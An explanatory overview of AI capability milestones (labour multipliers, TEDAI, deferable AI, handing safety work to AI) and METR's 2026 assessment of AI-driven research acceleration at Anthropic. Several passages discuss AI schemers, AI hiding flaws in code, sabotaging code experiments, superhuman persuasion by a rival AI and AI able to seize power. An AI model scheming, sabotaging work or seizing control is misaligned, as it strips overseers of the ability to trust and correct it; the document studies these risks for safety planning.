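One common alternative describes an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a person. Greenblatt was not confident that length would be the key variable, and in December 2024 he didn't know how to measure it, even in principle, or what level AI had reached. A commenter added that success at a task depends on how much computing power the AI uses, so a task length means little unless that amount is specified.

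METR has since developed a measure of task length, which answers part of his complaint, but the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Greenblatt estimated that in 2026 AI could often complete software projects that would take a person several years, if the result was easy to check and the AI's budget was roughly what a person would cost. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* adds that the figure is much lower if the AI must succeed 90 per cent of the time. For engineering tasks picked at random inside an AI company, weighted by their value, Greenblatt's guess in *My picture of the present in AI* was only about five hours. A single task length can't describe AI with such an uneven record. A labour multiplier combines easy and hard tasks by their value to the company, but this makes it much harder to measure.

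Greenblatt had a different objection to the safety levels in Anthropic's safety policy, known as ASLs. At the time, Anthropic had not defined any level above ASL-3, and it intended to define the higher ones by the precautions an AI requires. An AI's level would therefore indicate its capabilities only indirectly, and people had misunderstood one another because they guessed differently about the future definitions. A single level could also cover a very wide range of capabilities. Greenblatt noted that, under a later version of the policy, ASL-3 security had to suffice for every AI from one that could automate an entry-level researcher's job up to one just short of dramatically accelerating overall progress.

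People disagree radically about which AIs fit descriptions such as "as smart as a junior engineer", as the comment about o3 illustrates. The speed of overall AI progress can be expressed as a number, but it depends on how many computers a company buys as well as on its AI. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which would multiply the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year even if AI gave the staff no help.

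The choice of measure can also affect when a company acts. Anthropic has a threshold at which AI doubles the company's overall pace of progress. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa calculates that Anthropic would reach it only when AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which would require automating more than 90 per cent of coding. By then the company would already have passed the threefold acceleration at which, according to the ai2040 roadmap, scheming would become a serious concern.

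## What it means to outperform the best human experts at nearly everything

The labour multiplier is less help at the upper level, top-expert-dominating AI or TEDAI, which Greenblatt defines by comparing AI with the best people instead. To reach this level under *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an AI must:

- strictly dominate top human experts
- do so at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do by remote work
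- accomplish those tasks at least twice as fast as the experts
- cost no more than five times as much as they do.

The experts in this comparison can use only the AI systems that were available by January 2023.

### What each condition excludes

To strictly dominate the experts, an AI has to beat them on each task, not just on average. A system that gives far better tax advice than any tax lawyer but is slightly worse at patent work than the best patent lawyers does not dominate lawyers. On a strict reading, matching the experts isn't enough either.

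The TEDAI standard is much higher than some definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* requires only that an AI match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. An AI could do that and still give worse tax advice than most accountants. No person comes close to the TEDAI standard, because it requires outperforming the top experts in nearly every field. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a similar threshold for what it calls "full" AGI, which it likens to the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts. Full AGI must also be able to acquire new skills and transfer its abilities to new areas. Greenblatt doesn't list this requirement separately, but an AI that couldn't learn would probably lose to experts at any task that takes months to master.

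The restriction to remote work excludes tasks that require hands. A TEDAI would have to read a patient's scans and plan the operation better than the best surgeon could from her desk, but it wouldn't have to operate. In chemistry, it would have to design experiments and guide a technician through them over a video call. TEDAI could therefore arrive in a world without capable robots.

Greenblatt specifies that "twice as fast" refers to the time taken to accomplish the task. A model that writes a hundred times faster than a person does not qualify if it needs forty attempts and ends up taking longer. This condition excludes systems that reach expert quality only after very long deliberation. Read literally, it is also hard to meet on tasks that consist mostly of waiting. If an experiment takes three weeks to run, an AI cannot finish in half the time unless it finds a shorter experiment.

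The January 2023 condition prevents the comparison from becoming circular. Without it, a chemist who passed every question to the AI and forwarded its answers would perform exactly as well as the AI, so the AI could never dominate her. Greenblatt also wanted to avoid comparing AI with future people whose abilities AI had greatly extended. A TEDAI therefore has to beat experts working more or less alone, but not experts working with a TEDAI. Such a team might still do slightly better than the AI by itself, for instance if the expert catches an occasional mistake.

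### Why Greenblatt changed the cost condition

Greenblatt originally required the AI to be half the price of the experts. He later realised that an AI meeting this condition could change prices enough that it no longer met it. Once AI beats top experts, employers will want to buy more of it and hire fewer people. That should raise the price of computing power and lower wages until employers have less reason to prefer one over the other.

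For example, an expert might charge $200 an hour for work that an AI can do for $80, which meets the original condition. Demand from employers then raises the cost of running the AI to $120, and the expert cuts her fee to $130. The AI now costs more than half her fee, so it no longer counts as a TEDAI, even though it is just as capable as before. It still qualifies under the new condition, which would allow it to cost up to $650.

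Greenblatt's prediction about prices excludes work that requires trust, for which employers might keep paying more for a person. It also does not account for how slowly wages often fall.

Another possible solution he mentions is to keep the requirement that AI be half the price, but calculate it with the wages and computing costs expected if AI had not automated any labour. In the example, the comparison would always be between $80 and $200. This would measure the AI's own efficiency better, but someone would have to estimate prices in a world without automation, and the estimate would get less reliable every year. The factor of five is simpler, though it could fail in an extreme case where wages collapsed while AI chips remained scarce. Employers might then pay more than five times an expert's wage for a vastly better AI, which would miss the threshold because demand had raised its price.

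The exact factor may not matter much. One commenter on the post argued that the gap between what an AI can do at a reasonable cost and what it can do at an absurd cost may remain small. Most improvements would then make affordable what had previously been possible only at an absurd cost. If so, changing the limit from five times the cost to two or ten times would not greatly change which generation of AI first qualified.

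### Three ways the label could mislead

Many jobs depend on knowledge that is useful in only one workplace. Someone who has run the same hospital's payroll for twenty years knows which managers submit their overtime late and which old database needs restarting on Fridays. She is the world's leading expert on that payroll. If running it counts as a separate task, an AI could outperform every expert in physics, programming, law and military strategy and still not outperform her, or millions of other people with similar local knowledge, at their own jobs. TEDAI in this literal sense might not arrive until long after AI had surpassed people at everything that matters for safety planning.

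It seems sensible to set such knowledge aside, and a later comment by Greenblatt offers a way to do so. In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, he wrote that TEDAI should also beat human experts in any reasonably important field of research and development when the work is purely remote, and that an employer should certainly prefer hiring the AI to hiring the top human expert. Greenblatt was writing about research, but the hiring comparison is useful here because a newly hired expert would not know about the hospital's database either. It therefore compares the person and the AI on general skill and how quickly they learn the job.

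A different problem arises because AI's abilities are uneven. An AI that beats experts even at the tasks it finds hardest is probably far ahead of them at most others. How far ahead depends on how uneven it is, as a simple model shows. Suppose that one could measure an AI's lead over the top expert at every task, and that these leads followed a bell curve. The AI's average lead would then have to be a certain number of standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely values are spread:

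| Share of tasks at which the AI beats the top expert | Required average lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 3.1 |

An AI whose abilities were equally strong relative to the best human experts at every task would need only a slight lead to outperform them at nearly everything. If its abilities varied a great deal, it would be much better than the experts at a typical task by the time it beat them at 99 per cent of tasks.

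Real tasks may not follow a bell curve, and developers can work on an AI's weak points without improving everything else. That would make its abilities more even and reduce the average lead it needed. Still, the model conflicts somewhat with Greenblatt's guess that TEDAI would generally feel about as smart as a top human expert and dominate because of its other advantages. His guess is plausible if advantages such as speed and wide knowledge make up for most of the AI's weaknesses. If they don't, the first TEDAI will be much smarter than top experts in many fields.

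The label also suggests that human experts would be obsolete, which the conditions don't require. If an AI can cost five times as much as an expert, some human labour is still worth buying. A company that needs a contract translated might have to choose between an excellent translator for $400 and a slightly better AI for $2,000. It would often choose the translator, even if the AI finished in half the time. The original cost condition came closer to describing a world where nobody had a reason to hire people for this work.

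Whether AI costs less than a human expert matters more to an economist than to a safety planner. An AI company might pay five times an expert's salary for AI that does its most important research better and faster. The company's own researchers could then contribute little while human translators still had plenty of customers. It is therefore safer to read TEDAI as a claim about whether AI or human experts do better work than as a claim about who will still have a job.

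### The AI Futures Project's version

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of capability, spells the term TED-AI. Under its short definition, a TED-AI has to match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI that only equals the experts meets this definition, whereas Greenblatt requires the AI to be strictly better. The short definition also has no requirements for speed or cost.

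Both definitions contain the phrase "virtually all". A reader of a later forecast by the AI Futures Project objected that the definition is useless unless somebody specifies what "virtually" means. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light. The energy required grows without limit as a ship approaches that speed, so 99 per cent is much harder to reach than 98 per cent. The bell-curve model partly supports this objection, since an AI must be considerably more capable to beat experts at 99.9 per cent of tasks than at 95 per cent.

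A note to the 2025 model partly answers the objection by defining a TED-AI, for the model's purposes, as a system that could fully automate 95 per cent of remote-work jobs in the United States. The AI Futures Project imagines placing the system in the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The AI could spend those months learning how the hospital works, which would help it with the payroll.

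The system doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, because there might not be enough computers. But it must be able to do any 10 per cent of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. If computing needs grow in proportion to the number of jobs, a system that barely met this condition could do about 20 per cent of remote jobs using all of that computing power. Most remote workers could therefore keep their jobs for some time after TED-AI arrived because of a shortage of chips.

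The 95 per cent figure is clearer than "virtually all", but it measures something slightly different, because most people in remote jobs are not the best in the world at their work. An AI might fully automate a bookkeeper's job by doing it as well as an ordinary bookkeeper, which is far below the level needed to outperform the best accountants. The figure also counts all jobs equally. If one remote worker in fifty does advanced research, an AI could fail at all of those jobs and still automate 98 per cent of the total.

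In the 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt similarly worried that the AI Futures version was "a bit weaker than they intended", so he added the condition about important fields of research. The condition makes the level more demanding in the area that matters most for the feedback loop in AI development, though people may disagree about which fields are "reasonably important".

Forecasts for the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable. The AI Futures Project also cautions that its model translates an AI's ability at AI research into general ability only very roughly. The model mainly covers how AI automates and speeds up software research, so its TED-AI results depend on a guess about how well other abilities keep pace.

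### An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at vision

An example makes the differences between these versions clearer. Suppose an AI proves theorems better than any mathematician and writes better software than any engineer, at ten times their speed and a tenth of their cost, but is poor at work that depends heavily on vision. It misreads crowded engineering drawings, overlooks faint shadows on X-rays and can't tell whether a page layout looks right.

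This AI is not a TEDAI under Greenblatt's original definition, because people can examine drawings and X-rays remotely, and such work is too common to dismiss as an exception to "virtually all". In a comment on his own post, Greenblatt named vision as a weakness that an AI might have to overcome to become a TEDAI. He added that AI that can fully automate AI research would probably come earlier, and that he wished he had included it as a separate level. The AI in the example might already be able to do that research, since most of it consists of code, mathematics and text.

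Setting job-specific knowledge aside doesn't change the result. The AI would qualify if its only problem were that it didn't know a particular hospital's filing system, since a new radiologist wouldn't know it either. But it would be weak at reading X-rays in any hospital. It also fails the test of whether an employer would hire it over the top expert in any important field of research. A laboratory developing new ways to detect tumours would still want the radiologist, and a company designing jet engines would still want someone who could read the drawings.

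Under the AI Futures version, the result depends on how many jobs require good vision. The AI could still be a TED-AI if poor vision prevented it from doing 3 per cent of remote jobs, but not if the figure were 15 per cent. An AI that is a superb programmer and has the resources of a large technology company might also use the three months of preparation to build a better vision system. If the improved system counts as the same AI, it could qualify despite starting with poor vision.

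A safety planner should probably worry about this AI whichever label it gets, because poor vision would do little to stop it from finding software flaws or sabotaging an experiment that consists entirely of code.

### How much TEDAI might speed up research

Greenblatt guessed that TEDAI might accelerate research labour more than 30 times. He had also seen rough calculations that put the speed-up in overall AI progress at about 15 times, which would compress a year of progress into three and a half weeks. He called the speed-up "very unclear" and highly dependent on circumstances.

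The two figures are consistent only under certain assumptions. Greenblatt's conversion from labour to progress attributes 40 per cent of AI progress to software. A 30x AI would therefore speed up overall progress by at most 12.6 times, even if the company never ran short of computing power. To reach 15 times, the company would need a 36x AI if none of the extra labour were wasted, or a 71x AI if half of it were. If software accounted for 80 per cent of progress, a 36x AI would be enough even with half of the extra labour wasted. Greenblatt did not claim that the calculations he had seen used his formula, so this checks the size of their results but does not show that they are wrong.

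A TEDAI that only just met Greenblatt's conditions might provide much less than a 30x acceleration. On the labour scale, a company can spend as much on AI as on salaries. If it employs 1,000 top experts and AI costs five times as much as they do for the same work, it can buy the work of only 200 more. That adds about a fifth to its labour, although the AI's higher speed and quality would make the real gain somewhat larger. A company with less outstanding staff would gain more from expert-level help. To give the company of experts 30 times its original labour, AI would have to do the same work for about a twenty-ninth of what the experts cost. Greenblatt's guess of 30x therefore fits a TEDAI that is far cheaper than his definition requires, or far better than the experts.

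He names cost, speed and how easily researchers can divide up the work as the main sources of uncertainty. If the AI is cheap to run, a company can run many copies, which helps greatly when the research consists of a thousand separate experiments. If the research consists of fifty steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, most copies will have nothing to do, and the company would gain more from an AI that completed each step faster.

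Greenblatt also guessed that TEDAI could handle tasks that take a person more than a year. Completing tasks of that length is no longer enough to identify TEDAI, because he also reports that AI in 2026 could often complete software projects that long if the results were easy to check. TEDAI would have to complete equally long projects in fields where results are hard to check.

### Generally superhuman AI

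Greenblatt places very generally superhuman AI above TEDAI. Such an AI is qualitatively much more capable than people, greatly dominates them at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is also faster. Its lead over people is larger than a TEDAI's. A TEDAI might produce a better proof than the best mathematician by drawing on a wider range of known results and trying more approaches, and other mathematicians could probably follow it. A generally superhuman AI might rely on concepts that mathematicians could not learn in the time available. Greenblatt considers this level much less precisely defined than TEDAI.

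The AI Futures Project tries to quantify a similar level, which it calls artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The size of a profession could distort this comparison, because a field with few practitioners may have a weak champion. The project therefore uses the median of a hypothetical group in which everyone who took the SAT, an American university admissions test, had trained professionally for the task.

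To measure the distances, the model asks how rare a given level of ability would be if one could draw an unlimited number of people from the same population. It converts that rarity into standard deviations on a bell curve. With the median person at zero and the best person at *b*, an ASI is at:

*b* + 2*b* = 3*b*

If the best person is one in a million, she is about 4.8 standard deviations above the median, and an ASI is about 14.3 above it. Fewer than one person in 10⁴⁵ would have that much ability. No test could confirm this figure, because no population is large enough to contain a person to compare with the AI. By this calculation, the AI Futures Project has in mind an AI much further above the best experts than those experts are above their ordinary colleagues.

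## The capability needed before safety work can be handed over to AI

Safety planners also use two capability levels between transformatively useful AI and TEDAI. An AI company reaches full automation of AI research when its progress would continue at about its former pace without human labour. Deferable AI is capable enough to take over all safety work, including strategy. The term describes only capability, so a deferable AI can still be a schemer, and handing the work over to it isn't necessarily safe.

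Greenblatt thinks full automation will probably come before TEDAI. In Redwood Research's 2026 post on deferring to AIs, he describes the AIs that could take over safety work as somewhat more capable than full automation requires.

Deferable AI may well come before TEDAI, though Greenblatt doesn't compare the two. A TEDAI has to beat the experts at almost everything, including reading X-rays. Greenblatt thinks an AI that takes over safety work can be worse than people at parts of the job, as long as its strengths make up for its weaknesses.

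### What a company would lose without its staff

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposes a test for whether the leading AI company has fully automated its research. The company passes if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 per cent. Cotra admits that the figure is arbitrary.

Cotra defines three more milestones by how much output a sector would lose without people or without machines. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants. If the people left instead, the farms would produce nothing. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because farming depends on both people and machines.

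A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when losing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person who teams up with a computer can do no better than accept all its moves.

These invented figures show how AI research might pass the milestones, with normal progress set at 100:

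| Stage | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 21 | 20 |
| Full automation, by Cotra's test | 80 | 5 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 3 |

In this example, a company at parity would still lose almost four fifths of its progress if its staff left. Parity could therefore come well before full automation, although Cotra describes full automation as only somewhat beyond it.

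Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it. When Cotra wrote, she thought AI had not reached adequacy in AI research and that a company run by AI agents alone would get stuck within weeks, though she would not have been very surprised to be wrong. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

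In 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, almost double his earlier estimate, according to Redwood Research. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from August 2026, he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats every person at any job, including jobs it has to learn after starting, around 2033. But he also thought the second would probably arrive within a year of the first. These estimates are consistent if the gap is usually short but lasts several years in some scenarios.

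AI that beats everyone at any job is close to TEDAI. Greenblatt's median guess was that fully automated research would produce four or five years of progress in one year. If a company let this happen, its AI might become deferable and then reach TEDAI within that year, leaving only months in between to hand over safety work.

### What safety work requires beyond research skill

Cotra's milestones apply to each sector separately, so a company could be beyond parity in capability research while its AI was still hopeless at safety strategy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt explained why AI research suits automation. Someone trying to halve a model's training time can measure partial progress, and improvements usually add up without interfering with one another. A company can also train AI on many small versions of the same task.

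Decisions about safety strategy rarely provide such feedback. Suppose an AI is lobbying a government for safety rules and has to decide how much of its persuasive power to use. A rival company's AI, which it believes to be a schemer, may already be using superhuman persuasion. Greenblatt gives this as an example of a task that depends heavily on value judgements. No benchmark could show whether the AI had chosen the right amount of persuasion.

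He suggests that a reasonable target is AI about as good as top human experts at safety research and at making the whole situation go well. Such an AI would have to foresee safety problems and decide when to make AI more capable and when to wait. It would also need good epistemics, the ability to form sound beliefs even when evidence is thin.

The AI would have to keep this up throughout an enormous project. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, which would amount to a decade or two of work with almost nobody checking it. The copies might talk one another into false beliefs, as people in an echo chamber do.

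Greenblatt mostly rejects the common objection that good judgement in safety research must be very hard to achieve because researchers disagree so much. He thinks the judgement of several researchers who disagree sharply would be good enough, and gives as examples Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Nate Soares, who wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. Mistakes might make the work five times slower, but he doesn't expect them to increase the risk greatly if the AIs have a moderate amount of time. He also points out that the same disagreements would affect human researchers if they did the work themselves.

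A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post about a similar handover, asks how people could know that an AI can tell good alignment arguments from bad ones if they can't do so themselves. The commenter imagines that in 2020 Open Philanthropy wanted an AI that would honestly say whether the organization's forecast of AGI in 2050 was groundless, but could train the AI only on material the organization had produced. The AI might just learn to repeat the forecast.

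Greenblatt's partial answer is that people can test an AI's way of reasoning more thoroughly than a person's. They can restrict what the AI knows, have it weigh evidence in a particular way and see how well it predicts things they can check. But he concedes that test questions resembling the real ones might be hard to find.

The gap from full automation up to deferable AI depends partly on what companies train their AI to do. They have strong commercial reasons to automate AI research and weaker ones to improve judgement that customers can't measure. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* calls the minimum level for handing over "Min-H". The roadmap accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The distillation warns that AI may already be speeding up capability research enormously when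 it reaches Min-H, if handing over requires hard-to-check conceptual research that AI is especially bad at.

Greenblatt therefore wants developers to improve AI's judgement deliberately, for instance by training it on forecasting or on games that require decisions under great uncertainty. People could also keep making the strategic decisions for a while and hand over the rest.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

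The AI Futures Project's draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions. A company hands over trust when an AI could do it serious harm and it relies on the AI not to. It hands over decisions when the AI in practice determines what happens, even if a person still has to approve it. The draft compares this to a child king with a trusted grand vizier. The king's word is law, but you would need to study the vizier to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

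If AI writes most of a company's code and could hide flaws in it that nobody would find, the company is already trusting the AI on a small scale, perhaps without meaning to. This doesn't require deferable AI, since an AI might be good enough at hacking to take over the company's computers while still giving poor strategic advice. Greenblatt thinks it's possible, though unlikely, that AI could take over the world before it can do all safety work.

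Handing over decisions requires more than honesty and obedience. In another of the draft's examples, a nonprofit board is choosing a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board or disobey it, but she has different values and takes more risks than its members would like. The board could be right not to hire her even if its members trusted her.

The AI Futures Project expects most people in charge of powerful AI to trust it too early and then wait too long to let it make decisions. For a time, AI would be able to seize power if it wanted to, while people would still be slowing down work that it could do better.

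One commenter finds the idea of handing over trust unclear. A company's employees could destroy it if they all agreed to, but that doesn't mean the shareholders have handed over trust to them. The draft also describes AIs that monitor one another both as a possible way to avoid handing over trust and as an extreme form of doing so. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight the AIs face and whether there is one central AI or many competing ones. A company could answer those questions without identifying when it handed over trust.

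Greenblatt replied that by deference he meant handing AIs about 100 per cent of decisions, at least those about safety at an AI company. For this to go well, the AIs have to be wise and competent at work that is extremely hard to check, genuinely try to do it well, and not seek power. He suspected that wisdom and genuine effort might be harder to achieve in practice than the absence of power-seeking. He also thought it could be right to defer despite a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Another commenter urged people not to treat that as reasonable merely because companies will probably do it.

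### The case for handing over at the minimum level

Greenblatt's advice to hand over at only slightly above the minimum capability level is mainly for a company in a hurry. He says a rushed handover poses huge risks, and he would much prefer to gain more time for safety work first.

He expects weaker AI to be less likely to scheme. People can also judge its work on a given task more easily, which should help them train it to try hard even at work they can't check. The company has a better chance of containing it during training and in the months before the handover, and it would do less damage if somebody stole or misused it.

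A more capable AI would work faster, but Greenblatt doubts the extra speed would matter much. AI might work 20 times as fast as people at the minimum level and 500 times as fast at a higher level, but people would need at least a few months to make either handover safe.

Suppose these preparations take four months and the AI then has a year's worth of work to do before a better successor takes over. The work would take about two and a half weeks at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times, so the preparations would take up most of the time either way. Ten years' worth of work would take six months at the lower speed and about a week at the higher one. Including the preparations, the faster AI would then finish in less than half the time the slower one would need.

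Greenblatt's argument is therefore much stronger if the first AI can hand the work to a more capable AI fairly soon. He expects it could, because it would work fast enough to have plenty of time to investigate whether doing so was a good idea.

He also worries that companies might put off preparing for the handover. Handing safety work over to AI sounds scarier than training a more powerful model, so a company might keep training instead, perhaps with safety as its excuse.

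His advice has exceptions. Greater capability might make AI better and more reliable at hard-to-check work, and the company would have to weigh this against a higher risk of scheming, which he thinks would be hard to estimate. The minimum level would also matter less to a company that used AI's help to gain a decade or more for safety work.

### The basin of good deference

The first AI to take over safety work doesn't have to be perfect if it can make each new generation of AI more trustworthy and more competent than the last. Greenblatt describes an AI that is good enough to do this as being in a "Basin of Good Deference". The improvement is like a ball rolling towards the bottom of a basin from anywhere inside it.

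The idea extends an older one about corrigible AI, which accepts correction from the people in charge of it. If an AI were corrigible enough, it would help those people make it more corrigible. Greenblatt also requires wisdom and competence, because an obedient AI with poor judgement could build a dangerous successor by mistake.

A made-up example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose an AI inside the basin has 10 serious flaws in its judgement. When it builds its successor, it repairs 6 and introduces 2, so the successor has 6. Another AI, outside the basin, has 40 flaws, which make it worse at noticing flaws. It repairs 5 and introduces 12, so its successor has 47.

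The AIs would also have to deal with rivals and other outside threats while doing this. Greenblatt says keeping each generation in the basin might take almost no effort, or ten times as much as making it more capable. The AIs could gain time by negotiating with rivals or persuading other companies to use safer methods. If the handover starts well, he gives them a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps one month, though he puts a question mark after the figure.

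That estimate assumes a good start, and Greenblatt is much less sure how to achieve one. He feels "pretty confident" that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works, how easily an AI could end up in it and whether it is real. He says "we don't really know" how good an AI has to be. He supports the idea of a basin with reasoning rather than experiments.

If there is no basin, AI could still take over some tasks, but people couldn't rely on it to keep making its successors trustworthy. They would need another solution, such as pausing for several decades while human researchers worked on alignment. Greenblatt thinks a more plausible worry is that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

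### Whether deferable AI would already be far superhuman

Human experts can learn a lot from a few examples. A strategist may see only a handful of comparable crises in her career and still handle the next one better. Because safety strategy also offers little data, an AI might have to learn as efficiently as she does before it could take over this work. Greenblatt worries that such an AI would soon surpass her, because it could learn from far more experience than any person.

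For example, a thousand copies running at 50 times human speed would gain 1.2 million hours of experience a day, equal to 15 working lives of 80,000 hours each. If they could pool what they learned and didn't have to wait for slow events in the outside world, they might soon be far ahead of every expert.

AI capable enough to take over safety work would then already be far superhuman, or could become so in less than a month. The company would have little or no time to hand over to AI of roughly expert level. Transformatively useful AI could still arrive earlier. Greenblatt thinks AI could probably speed up AI research massively without learning this efficiently. But the people supervising it would have to prepare for a much larger jump in capability.

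Greenblatt guesses that AI can take over safety work without learning as efficiently as top experts, and he thinks it would be better to hand the work over before AI learns that efficiently. He suggests that AI could compensate by using more data and its other advantages over people. The point about data is less convincing because the worry is about questions on which there is little data, so AI would have to learn from related questions instead.

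He gives no probability for his guess and says he is "not confident" in it. He has no solution if the guess is wrong, and says this doubt makes handing over look substantially less attractive compared with other options.

Part of the gap might remain if learning like an expert took enormous computing power. AI could then learn this way for the few tasks that required it, but using the same method to train on huge amounts of data would be too expensive.

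However, Greenblatt expects AI at this stage to be fairly good at learning from limited data. With a lot of computing power, it might even match people. Many ordinary jobs require workers to keep learning, so companies may have developed human-like learning by then for commercial reasons, even if safety work doesn't require it.

Cotra's forecast leaves a little more time. She expects AI that can learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need, but only as a result of the process that takes AI research to supremacy. A company might be able to hand over safety work before then, but she estimates that AI research would go from parity to supremacy within a year.

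## How much AI speeds up research in 2026

In November 2026, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the extra speed came from using AI in its own research. The assessment covers research that makes AI more capable. There is much less evidence about how much AI speeds up safety research, which matters more for deciding whether an AI is transformatively useful.

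### METR's study of Anthropic

A small METR team spent eleven weeks on the study, between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

The main publishable evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

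The result depends heavily on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

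The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. This is consistent with Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, which attributed the acceleration on three of its four metrics to reasoning models. A better training method can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

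People at Anthropic still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant. One employee told METR that they had found promising directions by giving Claude, Anthropic's AI, ten ideas at a time and seeing which ones worked. METR saw early signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

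### How reliable the doubling is

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

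The philosopher Toby Ord has raised an objection that outsiders can check. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, he says, the index has risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index was just the part of the analysis Anthropic hadn't removed. He may be right, but to accept his reply, readers have to give more weight to evidence they can't see.

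The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. This may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across all of METR's analyses of the benchmarks, although Rodriguez says almost every version came out at around 2. She also says that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

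The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR disagrees, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the 80 per cent estimate.

The index could also mislead in either direction. It measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on ordinary work, and Infobae adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some benchmarks may miss real progress, since mathematics scores have barely accelerated even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

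The result surprised people who had thought about the question for years. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong.

### Why Anthropic says it has met its own threshold

Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in the September documentation for its Opus 5.5 model to 1.7 times in the later documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it included data from newer, unreleased models.

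Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of its pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect twice as much progress in a year as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the pace of the fastest extended progress it has made without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. A model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, is close to being able to do this.

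In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

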